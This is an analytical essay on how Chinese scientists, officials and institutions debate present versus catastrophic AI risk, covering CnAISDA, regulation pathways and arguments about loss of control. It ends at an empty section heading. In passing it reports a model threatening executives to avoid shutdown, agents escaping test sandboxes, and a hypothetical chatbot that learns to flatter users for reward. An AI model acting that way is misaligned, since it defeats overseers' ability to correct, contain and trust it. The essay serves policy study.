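# How Chinese scholars and institutions debate speculative and present AI risks

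## Who takes part in the debate and what its main terms mean

Chinese scientists, lawyers, policy researchers and officials disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention first. Some hold that future systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so research, testing and perhaps laws are needed in advance. Others find such fears too speculative to legislate on while people are losing money to AI-made fraud and may lose jobs to automation. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace the worry about catastrophe among technical experts in China to at least the late 2010s.

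China began regulating AI early and has done so piece by piece. The government issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022, and on chatbots and other generative AI in 2023, but it has no general AI law. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, and DeepSeek startled foreign investors when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

### The terms

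Present risks are harms that AI systems in use already cause or can be expected to cause, such as fraud, false content, data leaks, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is the chance of widespread harm that is hard to reverse, and it is called existential when human survival is at stake. The two categories overlap. Cyberattacks are everyday crimes, but Singer and colleagues count AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure as catastrophic. Discussion of catastrophe mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help.

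Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese policymakers have called for "controllable" AI in official documents for years, but this is not strong evidence that they worry about runaway machines. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that control can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi Jinping's speech at that conference is better evidence because he used the word *shikong*. As far as Arcesati knows, he had not used it about AI specifically before. She still finds it unclear whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it. An essay published a day earlier in the party's main theory journal seemed to stretch the idea of human control to include preserving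 human judgment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Speakers use different thresholds for AGI. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, presented a five-level definition in Paris in February 2025: pretrained language models, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception, and consciousness. He placed the technology at the time at the boundary between the second and third levels, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Someone who thinks AGI requires consciousness will find the subject more speculative than someone who thinks it requires only self-learning, even if they agree on every fact about existing models.

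### One word for safety and security

The hardest term to translate is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing attacks and threats to the state). The same word appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. Translators have to pick one English word, and the choice can change what a document seems to be about.

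Two documents issued about three months apart show how widely the meaning of *anquan* can vary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments and promised, among other things, to test their models. Scott Singer read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, released *anquan* standards for generative AI. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks, and the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample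 questions, sold as a supplement and partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs, two named none, and the third named some but added an account of the government's own work in the region.

China Media Project concludes that the companies' pledge also puts political security first, since ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a company can filter political content because it must and also worry that a model could help somebody build a weapon. But the warning about the word is sound, and a document's list of risks is a better guide to what it covers than its title. Later work supports the warning. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights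 Report July 2026* (2026) cites research which found that political requirements had increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI.

### The institutions

Almost everyone in the debate has some tie to the party-state. How close that tie is matters when judging whether a statement indicates policy.

The ministries and regulators can issue rules. The CAC, founded in 2014 to control online content, belongs to both the party and the government and has drafted most of the binding AI rules. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps to explain the order of that list of 31 risks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, the National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research, and the foreign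 ministry handles talks abroad. The ministries of public security and state security cover policing and intelligence. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 guide to the Chinese and American government offices that deal with AI, describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test advanced models often lack the authority to give orders, and the offices that have that authority lack the skill to test. It finds much the same gap in Washington.

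Technical bodies supply the regulators with expertise. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. Together with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center, it issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and remedies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, writes reports, evaluates and certifies AI products, and in practice runs an industry alliance that includes the large companies. These groups overlap in membership. When a TC260 working group on AI safety first met in March 2026, its chair was Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs came from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state center for evaluating information security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*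 reports that Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks. Days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which included the safety of agents, human-like chat services and personal data.

Several research institutes have government backing, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) works at the city level. Its director is Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risk.

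Tsinghua is the most influential university in the debate. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), works there, as do Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Much of the legal argument comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state academy, and from the China University of Political Science and Law, where Zhang Linghan teaches. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national aims, but scholars can disagree within those limits. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found the public debate on AI rules "unusually lively and open", perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had yet committed to a position.

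Companies take part as developers, signatories of safety commitments and lobbyists. Some also publish policy research. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has its own policy institute.

Much of what English readers know about the subject comes through Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, described it in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It publishes a regular newsletter, an annual report on AI safety in China and its own risk ratings of frontier models, and it hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference. Ng is also one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because Concordia AI works on AI safety, it has a stake in showing that China takes the subject seriously, and its choice of news leans toward extreme risks. But it also reports findings that weaken that case. *AI Safety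 in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, and *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a new standard on AI emergencies barely covered frontier risks. Concordia AI's accounts of what documents contain have earned more trust than any impression of momentum a reader may get from its headlines.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

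Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which a Chinese delegation attended. China announced its own fifteen months later, in February 2025. Before that, in June 2024, Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference grew more receptive to creating a Chinese institute, and in July a plenary meeting of the party leadership called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision, without specifying the risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the Chinese institute. When the international network of such institutes first met, in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not among the ten members.

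The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted on February 11, 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a network of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry. Beijing-AISI is not a member. A few months earlier, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, had named five likely partners for foreign AI safety institutes. Four of them joined CnAISDA, one as part of Tsinghua, but TC260, which writes the standards, did not.

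Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from having to pick a winner. The organizers said they had the government's support but did not say which department gave it. The network's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The English text of the declaration presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds.

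CnAISDA mainly speaks for China to institutes abroad. It hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in 2025, and it put its name to a second round of the companies' safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent from that round. In July 2026 CnAISDA gathered more than 70 people, including visitors from Britain, the United States and Singapore, for a closed workshop on testing and standards. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still described the association as "representing China".

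The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests companies' models itself. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research team or budget belonging to CnAISDA, and its website existed only in English. A year later Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that tests no models itself, though several of its members do. A CnAISDA statement is therefore good evidence of what well-connected scholars can agree on with official backing, but it does not bind any ministry.

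### From an essay to a rule

The best-documented case of scholarship turning into Chinese AI law concerns food delivery. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows the case from the finished regulation back to its origins. Sociologists, among them Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying delivery riders and describing how platforms used algorithms to control them. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work for a long exposé of riders who ran red lights to meet impossible delivery times, which spread fast and caused an outcry. In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. The CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms, signed on December 31, 2021, protects such workers' pay and rest in Article 20. Advisers who helped draft the regulation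 told Sheehan that the *Renwu* exposé prompted Article 20.

The rest of the same regulation grew out of more technical work. In early 2019 the CAC asked the industry alliance that CAICT runs to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A committee held workshops with academics and companies and drafted technical requirements, which the alliance was selling as a certification by 2020. A bureau of the CAC then wrote the rule. At this stage officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus and the ministries, then out for public comment, then back to the ministries before it becomes final. An idea can therefore start in an essay, move into a think-tank report and a standard, and end up in a rule, though many ideas skip a stage or go back one. Companies also introduce ideas this way.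 In May 2020 Tencent's institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a gentler name for deepfakes. State media had never used the phrase, but within two years it was in the title of a draft regulation.

Ideas about extreme risks have mostly not reached the last stage. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 advised providers to watch for models that deceive, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The document included no concrete tests, and Ng reports that the committee left those long-term risks out of the first draft when it began turning the document into a national standard. Several groups of scholars have written complete draft AI laws. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found no official draft.

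Some observers doubt that the scholars' debate matters much. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, says that academics still argue intensely while a more cautious government seems to take little from them. This is an insider's impression, not a finding based on a count of cases, and the same piece predicted that a new world AI body would replace CnAISDA, which had not happened by July 2026. But the delivery riders' case is not strong evidence against this view. Their cause involved millions of workers, named companies and public anger at a time when the CAC was writing rules quickly, and it had a *Renwu* article, which loss of control has not had.

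Scholars of extreme risk have access to China's leaders. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference mentions that the AI scientist Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a hint that the leadership is listening to the CnAISDA circle. They may be right, but outsiders can't tell who supplied the phrase.

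Evidence about Chinese views on AI risk comes at three levels: personal opinions, non-binding documents and binding rules. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from spring 2026, covers one of each. Legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" on AI. TC260 published a report on the threats from agents. The CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which has been in force since July 15, 2026 and is the only one of the three that companies must follow.

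The levels overlap, mostly in the middle. A TC260 standard can be formally voluntary, but developers must file public chatbots with the CAC, which judges the filings by such standards, so a single requirement in one can keep a product off the market. A speech by Xi doesn't bind companies, but it sets the direction for every ministry. A document without legal force may also be an early version of one that has it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads TC260's framework as a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations. This is a forecast, and it can be checked only against what the ministries later sign.

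## The dispute among scientists and philosophers over whether loss of control is a real prospect

The Chinese debate has no fixed equivalent of "speculative", the word English-language accounts often use to describe how Chinese doubters see catastrophic AI risk. The nearest expression is 科学臆想, roughly "scientific fantasies", from a 2015 column in the China Computer Federation's magazine, *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"). In it, William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that a viral American blog post on superintelligence contained such fantasies and hand-drawn charts with no sources or real data behind them (Wang, 2015). This criticism of a blogger's evidence falls well short of a claim that people can't lose control of a machine.

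Critics who dismiss the risk may be arguing that loss of control is impossible, that it is distant, that nobody has shown it to be real, or that talk of it distracts people from present harms. Fast progress in AI counts against the claim that loss of control is distant, but not against the claim that it is impossible. A scientist who thinks the danger is decades away may still want people to work on it now.

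### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. The starkest early Chinese warning about it came from Peking University. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote that if AI reaches the point where this process begins, the default outcome is bound to be a "certain disaster" (确定性灾难). The paper's seven authors included Gao Wen, a former dean at the university, and Huang Tiejun, who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project.

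They reason that people will be able to control the first agent they build well, but that it will then begin to design the rules of its own evolution, perhaps far more efficiently than people could. Each round of improvement speeds up the next, until the system is beyond human understanding. A weak system that people can control is no threat, but once it surpasses people in every ability, nobody can tell whether it will go on obeying. They call this moment the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Because such a system can work out new strategies for itself, they argue, its good behavior in early tests is weak evidence that it will be reliable later.

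If nobody can tell whether the system will obey, as this argument holds, disaster is possible, perhaps even likely, but it doesn't follow that disaster is certain. The warning also depends on an explosion happening, and Liu and colleagues give no probability for that. They asked for a controlled explosion, with starting conditions that keep the results acceptable to people, and did not conclude that research should stop. They are weakest on how to set those conditions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers including Huang, points out that Liu and colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a way to instill human values. They then say that reproducing those values would be very difficult and would work only in an emulation of a whole human brain.

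English readers often encounter the "disaster" sentence as a quotation. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote it alongside similar warnings. One is from Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems could fight people if they began defending a "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are among Chinese scientists.

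Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, raised the prospect of humans losing control of AI in his keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The keynote was about the move toward systems that understand goals, make plans and work with other agents, and Concordia AI reports that one of his slides dealt with safety. He argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and that once it runs its own training it will develop faster and could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing AI into use can give a company or a country a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

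Zheng's argument needs fewer assumptions than the Peking University group's. It requires no treachery by an AI, only a process that runs faster than its supervisors can follow. Skeptics can reply that scarce chips and slow experiments will hold such a process back, and one slide doesn't settle that question. But Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before, and his Politburo briefing had taken place only three months earlier, so the slide deserves more attention than its length suggests. The research he described is also under way in China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many Westerners realize. They miss it partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

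Andrew Yao bases his argument on the behavior of existing models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he spoke of the "existential risks" (生存性风险) of large language models and cited a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. He had already co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of more autonomous systems. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin, who like Yao are at Tsinghua University, also co-wrote it. Yao's example is useful because other laboratories can test for the same behavior. It shows that a model can act against a shutdown, but not that it could succeed.

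The worry has also spread beyond computer science. Li Yan, who directs an institute at the security think tank CICIR, sharply criticized the United States in a late 2025 interview. According to Concordia AI, she still named loss of control over self-learning systems as one of two global risks, along with strategic misjudgment between great powers.

### Consciousness and proof

Yu Hai, a humanities scholar, came closest to calling the danger impossible. At a Shanghai forum in July 2017, an engineer asked him about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had just told a Beijing audience that inorganic beings would gradually bring the human species to an end. In the exchange, printed by Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu agreed with Harari that machines so far have intelligence without consciousness, but he said Harari's prediction therefore fails, because it assumes conscious inorganic beings. He argued that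 a machine may learn what people like without understanding why they like *Hamlet*. He said no one could foresee whether engineers would ever be able to give a machine a mind, but he trusted people not to let their own creation destroy them.

Yu's objection works only if a system needs a mind to escape control, and there is little reason to believe it does. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, imagines a chatbot that is rewarded in training whenever a device detects that its user is happy. It learns to flatter the user and show only agreeable opinions. The chatbot needs no inner life to depart in this way from what its designers wanted. Wong then says nearly everyone agrees that agents that threaten humanity "can and will happen" if alignment fails, but Yu's disagreement shows that this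 overstates the consensus.

In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI separates two kinds of risk. He warns that machines that seem intelligent but aren't may still be very risky. He treats AI that evolves by itself as a further, long-term risk, because it might learn to use human limitations to reach its goals.

Some of the people who worry most are open to Yu's objection. Liu and colleagues list "autonomous consciousness" as one of three sources of danger, along with models that nobody can interpret and unreliable software and hardware. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang's phrase can be read as a mixture of lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. On that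 reading, his warning doesn't depend on machines having feelings. The Peking University paper is harder to defend this way, because it uses "consciousness" both for the ability to learn how to learn, which it recommends, and for whatever makes a system slip out of control.

Philosophers also disagree about machine minds. Zhao Tingyang, whose essay on superintelligence reached English readers through ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China*, counts only superintelligence as an existential risk. He separates it from four nearer worries: self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao draws the line at a machine that has a will of its own and can rewrite its own program, which existing computers cannot do in his sense. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma reject ChatGPT's kind of general AI as impossible in principle. But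 they think a machine could have features of consciousness, based on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. The two Xiamen University philosophers use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that people and such machines could live together in harmony.

An essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that the danger is unproven. It says climate change has measurable indicators and an increasingly firm scientific consensus, while nobody can convince everyone that the greatest AI risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something nobody has thought of yet. This is true, and it is a fair complaint against anyone who offers a precise probability of extinction. But the same uncertainty applies to mass unemployment, so it gives no reason to put present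 risks first. Disagreement about which risk is greatest is also not evidence that any one of them is small.

### Whether language models lead to general intelligence

Many senior Chinese scientists doubt that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will lead to general intelligence by themselves. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents this criticism in research papers, public statements and government plans. Most of the critics don't conclude from it that there is no known route to loss of control.

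Zhu Songchun told a Peking University forum in January 2025 that China should not copy the American focus on models that use vast amounts of data and computing power. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* summarizes his argument that China should instead try several routes at once, including modeling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data. That April he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He is also impatient with predictions of doom. In 2017 he complained that people kept bringing out a physicist who had studied black holes, and had never worked on AI, to predict the end of humanity. Yet Zhu heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and directs a state-backed program to build general AI. If he is right about how to build it, any danger will come from his approach rather than from the large models he criticizes.

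Others criticize the hype around AI. Fu quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, criticizing the habit of presenting isolated successes as general promises. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, said that large models were still far from being real tools of production. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin has a more principled objection. In *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?*, Xu and Chen argue that language processing trained on big data depends on human intelligence and handles metaphor, irony and puns poorly. They are objecting to a method, so Xu should not be counted among those who deny that people could lose control of AI.

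The early Chinese warnings didn't depend on language models. Liu and colleagues thought that improving narrow AI's algorithms could never produce general intelligence. They expected it to run on brain-like machines, built from the more detailed maps of animal and human brains that researchers might produce over the following twenty years.

Events in 2026 weakened the inference that language models can't escape control because they won't become AGI. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the American firm Frontier Security, cited by Thorbecke, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox (a closed test environment) during cybersecurity testing. A doubter can still argue that these systems lack general intelligence in Zhu's sense, but they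 got past their barriers before anyone had settled that question. Language models can therefore escape control, at least briefly and from a test, whether or not they can become AGI. They have also improved considerably since Sun doubted their use at work.

The same column notes that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-authored a recent company paper warning that the behavior of agents can be "untrustworthy". One word in a joint technical paper is weak evidence of whether he expects people to lose control of AI in general.

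### The argument from distance

At the 2017 forum in Shanghai, two humanities scholars debated two natural scientists. Wenhui Bao's *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车* (2017) reports that one of the scientists, Wei Hui, said people badly underestimate the complexity of human intelligence and realize this only when they try to simulate it. Liu and colleagues list two similar statements. In 2018, Zhang Bo wrote that the basic methods of AI were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. In 2020, the mathematician Xu Zongben estimated that it would take several decades, because the open problems were still fundamental questions of mathematics.

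Zhang later changed his position. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks fail in ways their makers can neither predict nor explain. He called this an immediate worry and pointed to fraud with deepfakes. At that time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. He has also warned on several occasions that people will lose control of machines that surpass them. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes, so he has some incentive to stress the problem. His position is still coherent, because people can already be losing control of AI even if general AI is far away.

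Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said they may therefore perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too. He also asked for a balance between development and managing risk. Xu said "maybe" and "may" throughout, but Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that the *New York Post* reported the same remarks with a "must".

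Xu accepts that the American reports may be true and asks why his own industry hasn't had the same experience. Qian accepts his premise: because progress is faster in the United States, people in its laboratories may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese ones. There is a serious argument for the conclusion, since researchers can't study a failure that their models are too weak to produce, and safeguards that nobody has tried on a dangerous model may turn out to be useless.

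The conclusion is still poor. The Kimi K3 case suggests that Chinese models have begun to have such problems at their current level. Thorbecke says acceleration is the wrong answer in both the United States and China, and adds that if Chinese systems are only months behind, they will probably behave in more worrying ways eventually. If so, the distance Xu describes leaves a few months to prepare. Chinese developers can also learn from other developers' accidents. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI said it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models.

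Xu's proposal to go closer in order to feel the danger works only if the first encounter is survivable, as a sandbox escape usually is. It also assumes that risk appears gradually, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Developers might get no warning during the development of the kind of system that Liu and colleagues describe, whose early behavior reveals nothing about its later behavior. Huawei also has an interest in faster development, because it is the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that would be needed. Xu said the same day that the company could not produce enough to meet demand.

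### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harm

Of the four charges, distraction has the fewest clear supporters among Chinese scientists and philosophers. Zhang Bo comes close when he insists on immediate worries, but he never asked people to stop thinking about superintelligence. Yuan goes further with a Marxist version in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, arguing that AI's benefits and risks both come from its uses, which depend in the end on a society's mode of production, meaning who owns the means of making things and how people work with them. If so, asking whether machines will rule over people focuses on the wrong party. One can accept most of this and still worry about losing control, because competition between companies and states is part of how a society produces, and in Zheng Nanning's account it also leads people to give up oversight for a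 temporary advantage.

The charge also assumes that fear of extinction takes up a large share of attention, but Chinese researchers who look at their own field report that it receives little. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), says scholars urgently need to open up the study of such risks. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that ethical codes and corporate self-regulation would largely fail to contain strong AI. Liu and colleagues complained a year later that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely looked at the safety of general AI. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Two-Step Control to Four-Step Avoidance"), still finds that existing work treats AI as an ordinary social risk and plays down its future effects. Academics routinely say that others have neglected their subject, so each complaint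 may be exaggerated, but it would be odd for three groups to overlook widespread attention to the same subject.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, wants planners to imagine an AI "Chernobyl". He proposes measures that don't require a belief in superintelligence: safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and spare capacity so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system.

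The best reply to the charge is that the same safeguards can often address both distant and present risks. Yao and Zhang (2024), in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, concede that existential risk presupposes general AI or superintelligence, and that both still face obstacles. But they trace most of the present problem to goal misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people meant, and say it has already caused trouble with algorithms and jobs. If they are right, the distant danger and part of the present harm have the same cause. Liu and colleagues give the example of doctors, who can't fully trust a diagnosis when nobody knows which facts about the patient produced it. Research that explained how such a system works would also help people check the goals of a much stronger one.

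Safeguards against present and speculative risks overlap only in part. Zhang Bo distinguishes deliberate misuse of AI (滥用) from accidents in its use (误用), and the overlap is much greater for accidents. Testing a system thoroughly and supervising it throughout its life should help against a biased algorithm today and an evasive agent later. Deliberate misuse calls for law and public scrutiny, as Zhang says, but tracking down people who run scams with cloned voices does nothing to restrain a system that improves itself. Research into a controlled intelligence explosion, in turn, doesn't help the victims of those scams. Someone still has to divide the budget between present and speculative risks, although shared safeguards make this easier.

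### Whether to build superintelligence at all

Two computer scientists argued over whether to pursue general AI in successive issues of the China Computer Federation's journal in early 2018. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Zhou Zhihua wrote that AI's recent progress had come from narrow systems and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at general AI. He advised against actively pursuing general AI because of the worries about it. Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue that humanity could not stay content with narrow AI and that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. Zhou's advice makes sense only if he thought general AI might be both achievable and dangerous, so his remark about mainstream researchers does not make him a sceptic. That remark is now out of date, since Zhu Songchun's institute openly pursues general AI with state backing.

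Zhang Yaqin, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, sounded torn on the question in 2023. Comparing AI to nuclear technology, he said that if humankind had a choice, it might be best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium. Wasil and Durgin rightly quote the remark as a warning, but by saying "if" he also expressed doubt that anyone has the choice.

Huang has changed his emphasis more often than anyone else in this debate. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would carry them beyond their physical limits, though he admitted that it might bring angels or devils. In 2021 he was one of seven co-authors on the paper about certain disaster, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up work on defenses while capabilities continued to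 grow, rather than hold capabilities back. His forecast of general AI around 2045 has hardly changed since at least 2015. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no sign that he regrets supporting the pause. It also finds that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research to match his talk of defenses.

That gap makes it unclear how sincere such statements are. The essay allows that some experts may talk about safety to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists, especially those who came to the subject late and have written little of substance on it. It doubts that they are performing for foreigners, because most of them were speaking in Chinese to Chinese audiences and nobody promoted their remarks abroad. This seems right, but an institute's spending is a better test of its sincerity.

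Zhou Bowen passes that test more easily. He says he has been thinking about general AI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety more recently. At the World AI Conference in 2024 he presented his "45-degree law", which holds that a plot of AI's safety against its capability should rise at 45 degrees, so that neither gets ahead of the other. He has since proposed a five-level scale on which systems at the fourth level, able to outdo 99 percent of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on and correct themselves. His laboratory in Shanghai does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

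Under the law, which is an answer to Zhou Zhihua, general AI should be built, but only as fast as safety allows. Its weakness is that safety has no unit of measurement, so nobody can tell when the line has dipped below 45 degrees. Some of the techniques meant to keep it from dipping are still research goals. Zhou Bowen describes his laboratory's SafeWork project as a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", but the training process for its main model, SafeWork-R1, doesn't obviously differ from the usual one.

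Philosophers have questioned the other proposed remedies. Yang Qingfeng (2025) of Fudan University reports in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* that critics often find Yoshua Bengio's plan for a "scientist AI" too idealistic. He thinks more highly of the logic behind superalignment, the attempt to keep systems smarter than people in line with human aims. He also observes that philosophers understand the danger as an existential problem, social scientists as an ontological risk, and natural scientists as a catastrophic risk.

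Zeng Yi is the most persistent Chinese voice for caution about building superintelligence. In 2023 he said that it might see people as people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to humans if they can't be kind to other forms of life. He added that humans, not AI, were the biggest obstacle to the two living together. In line with this view, his slides describe a shift from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis", but he remained concerned about the risks. On April 29, 2026, at the invitation of the American senator Bernie Sanders, he and Xue Lan joined a panel by video from China to discuss the dangers of runaway AI.

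Two months earlier, *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development* (2026) had carried his argument that safety should come first, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". A commentator from *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had interviewed him about an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. *China Daily* added its usual note that the views were not necessarily its own, but state media still printed the case for going slow on superintelligence while Chinese companies were racing to build more capable models.

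## What surveys show about Chinese opinion on AI risk

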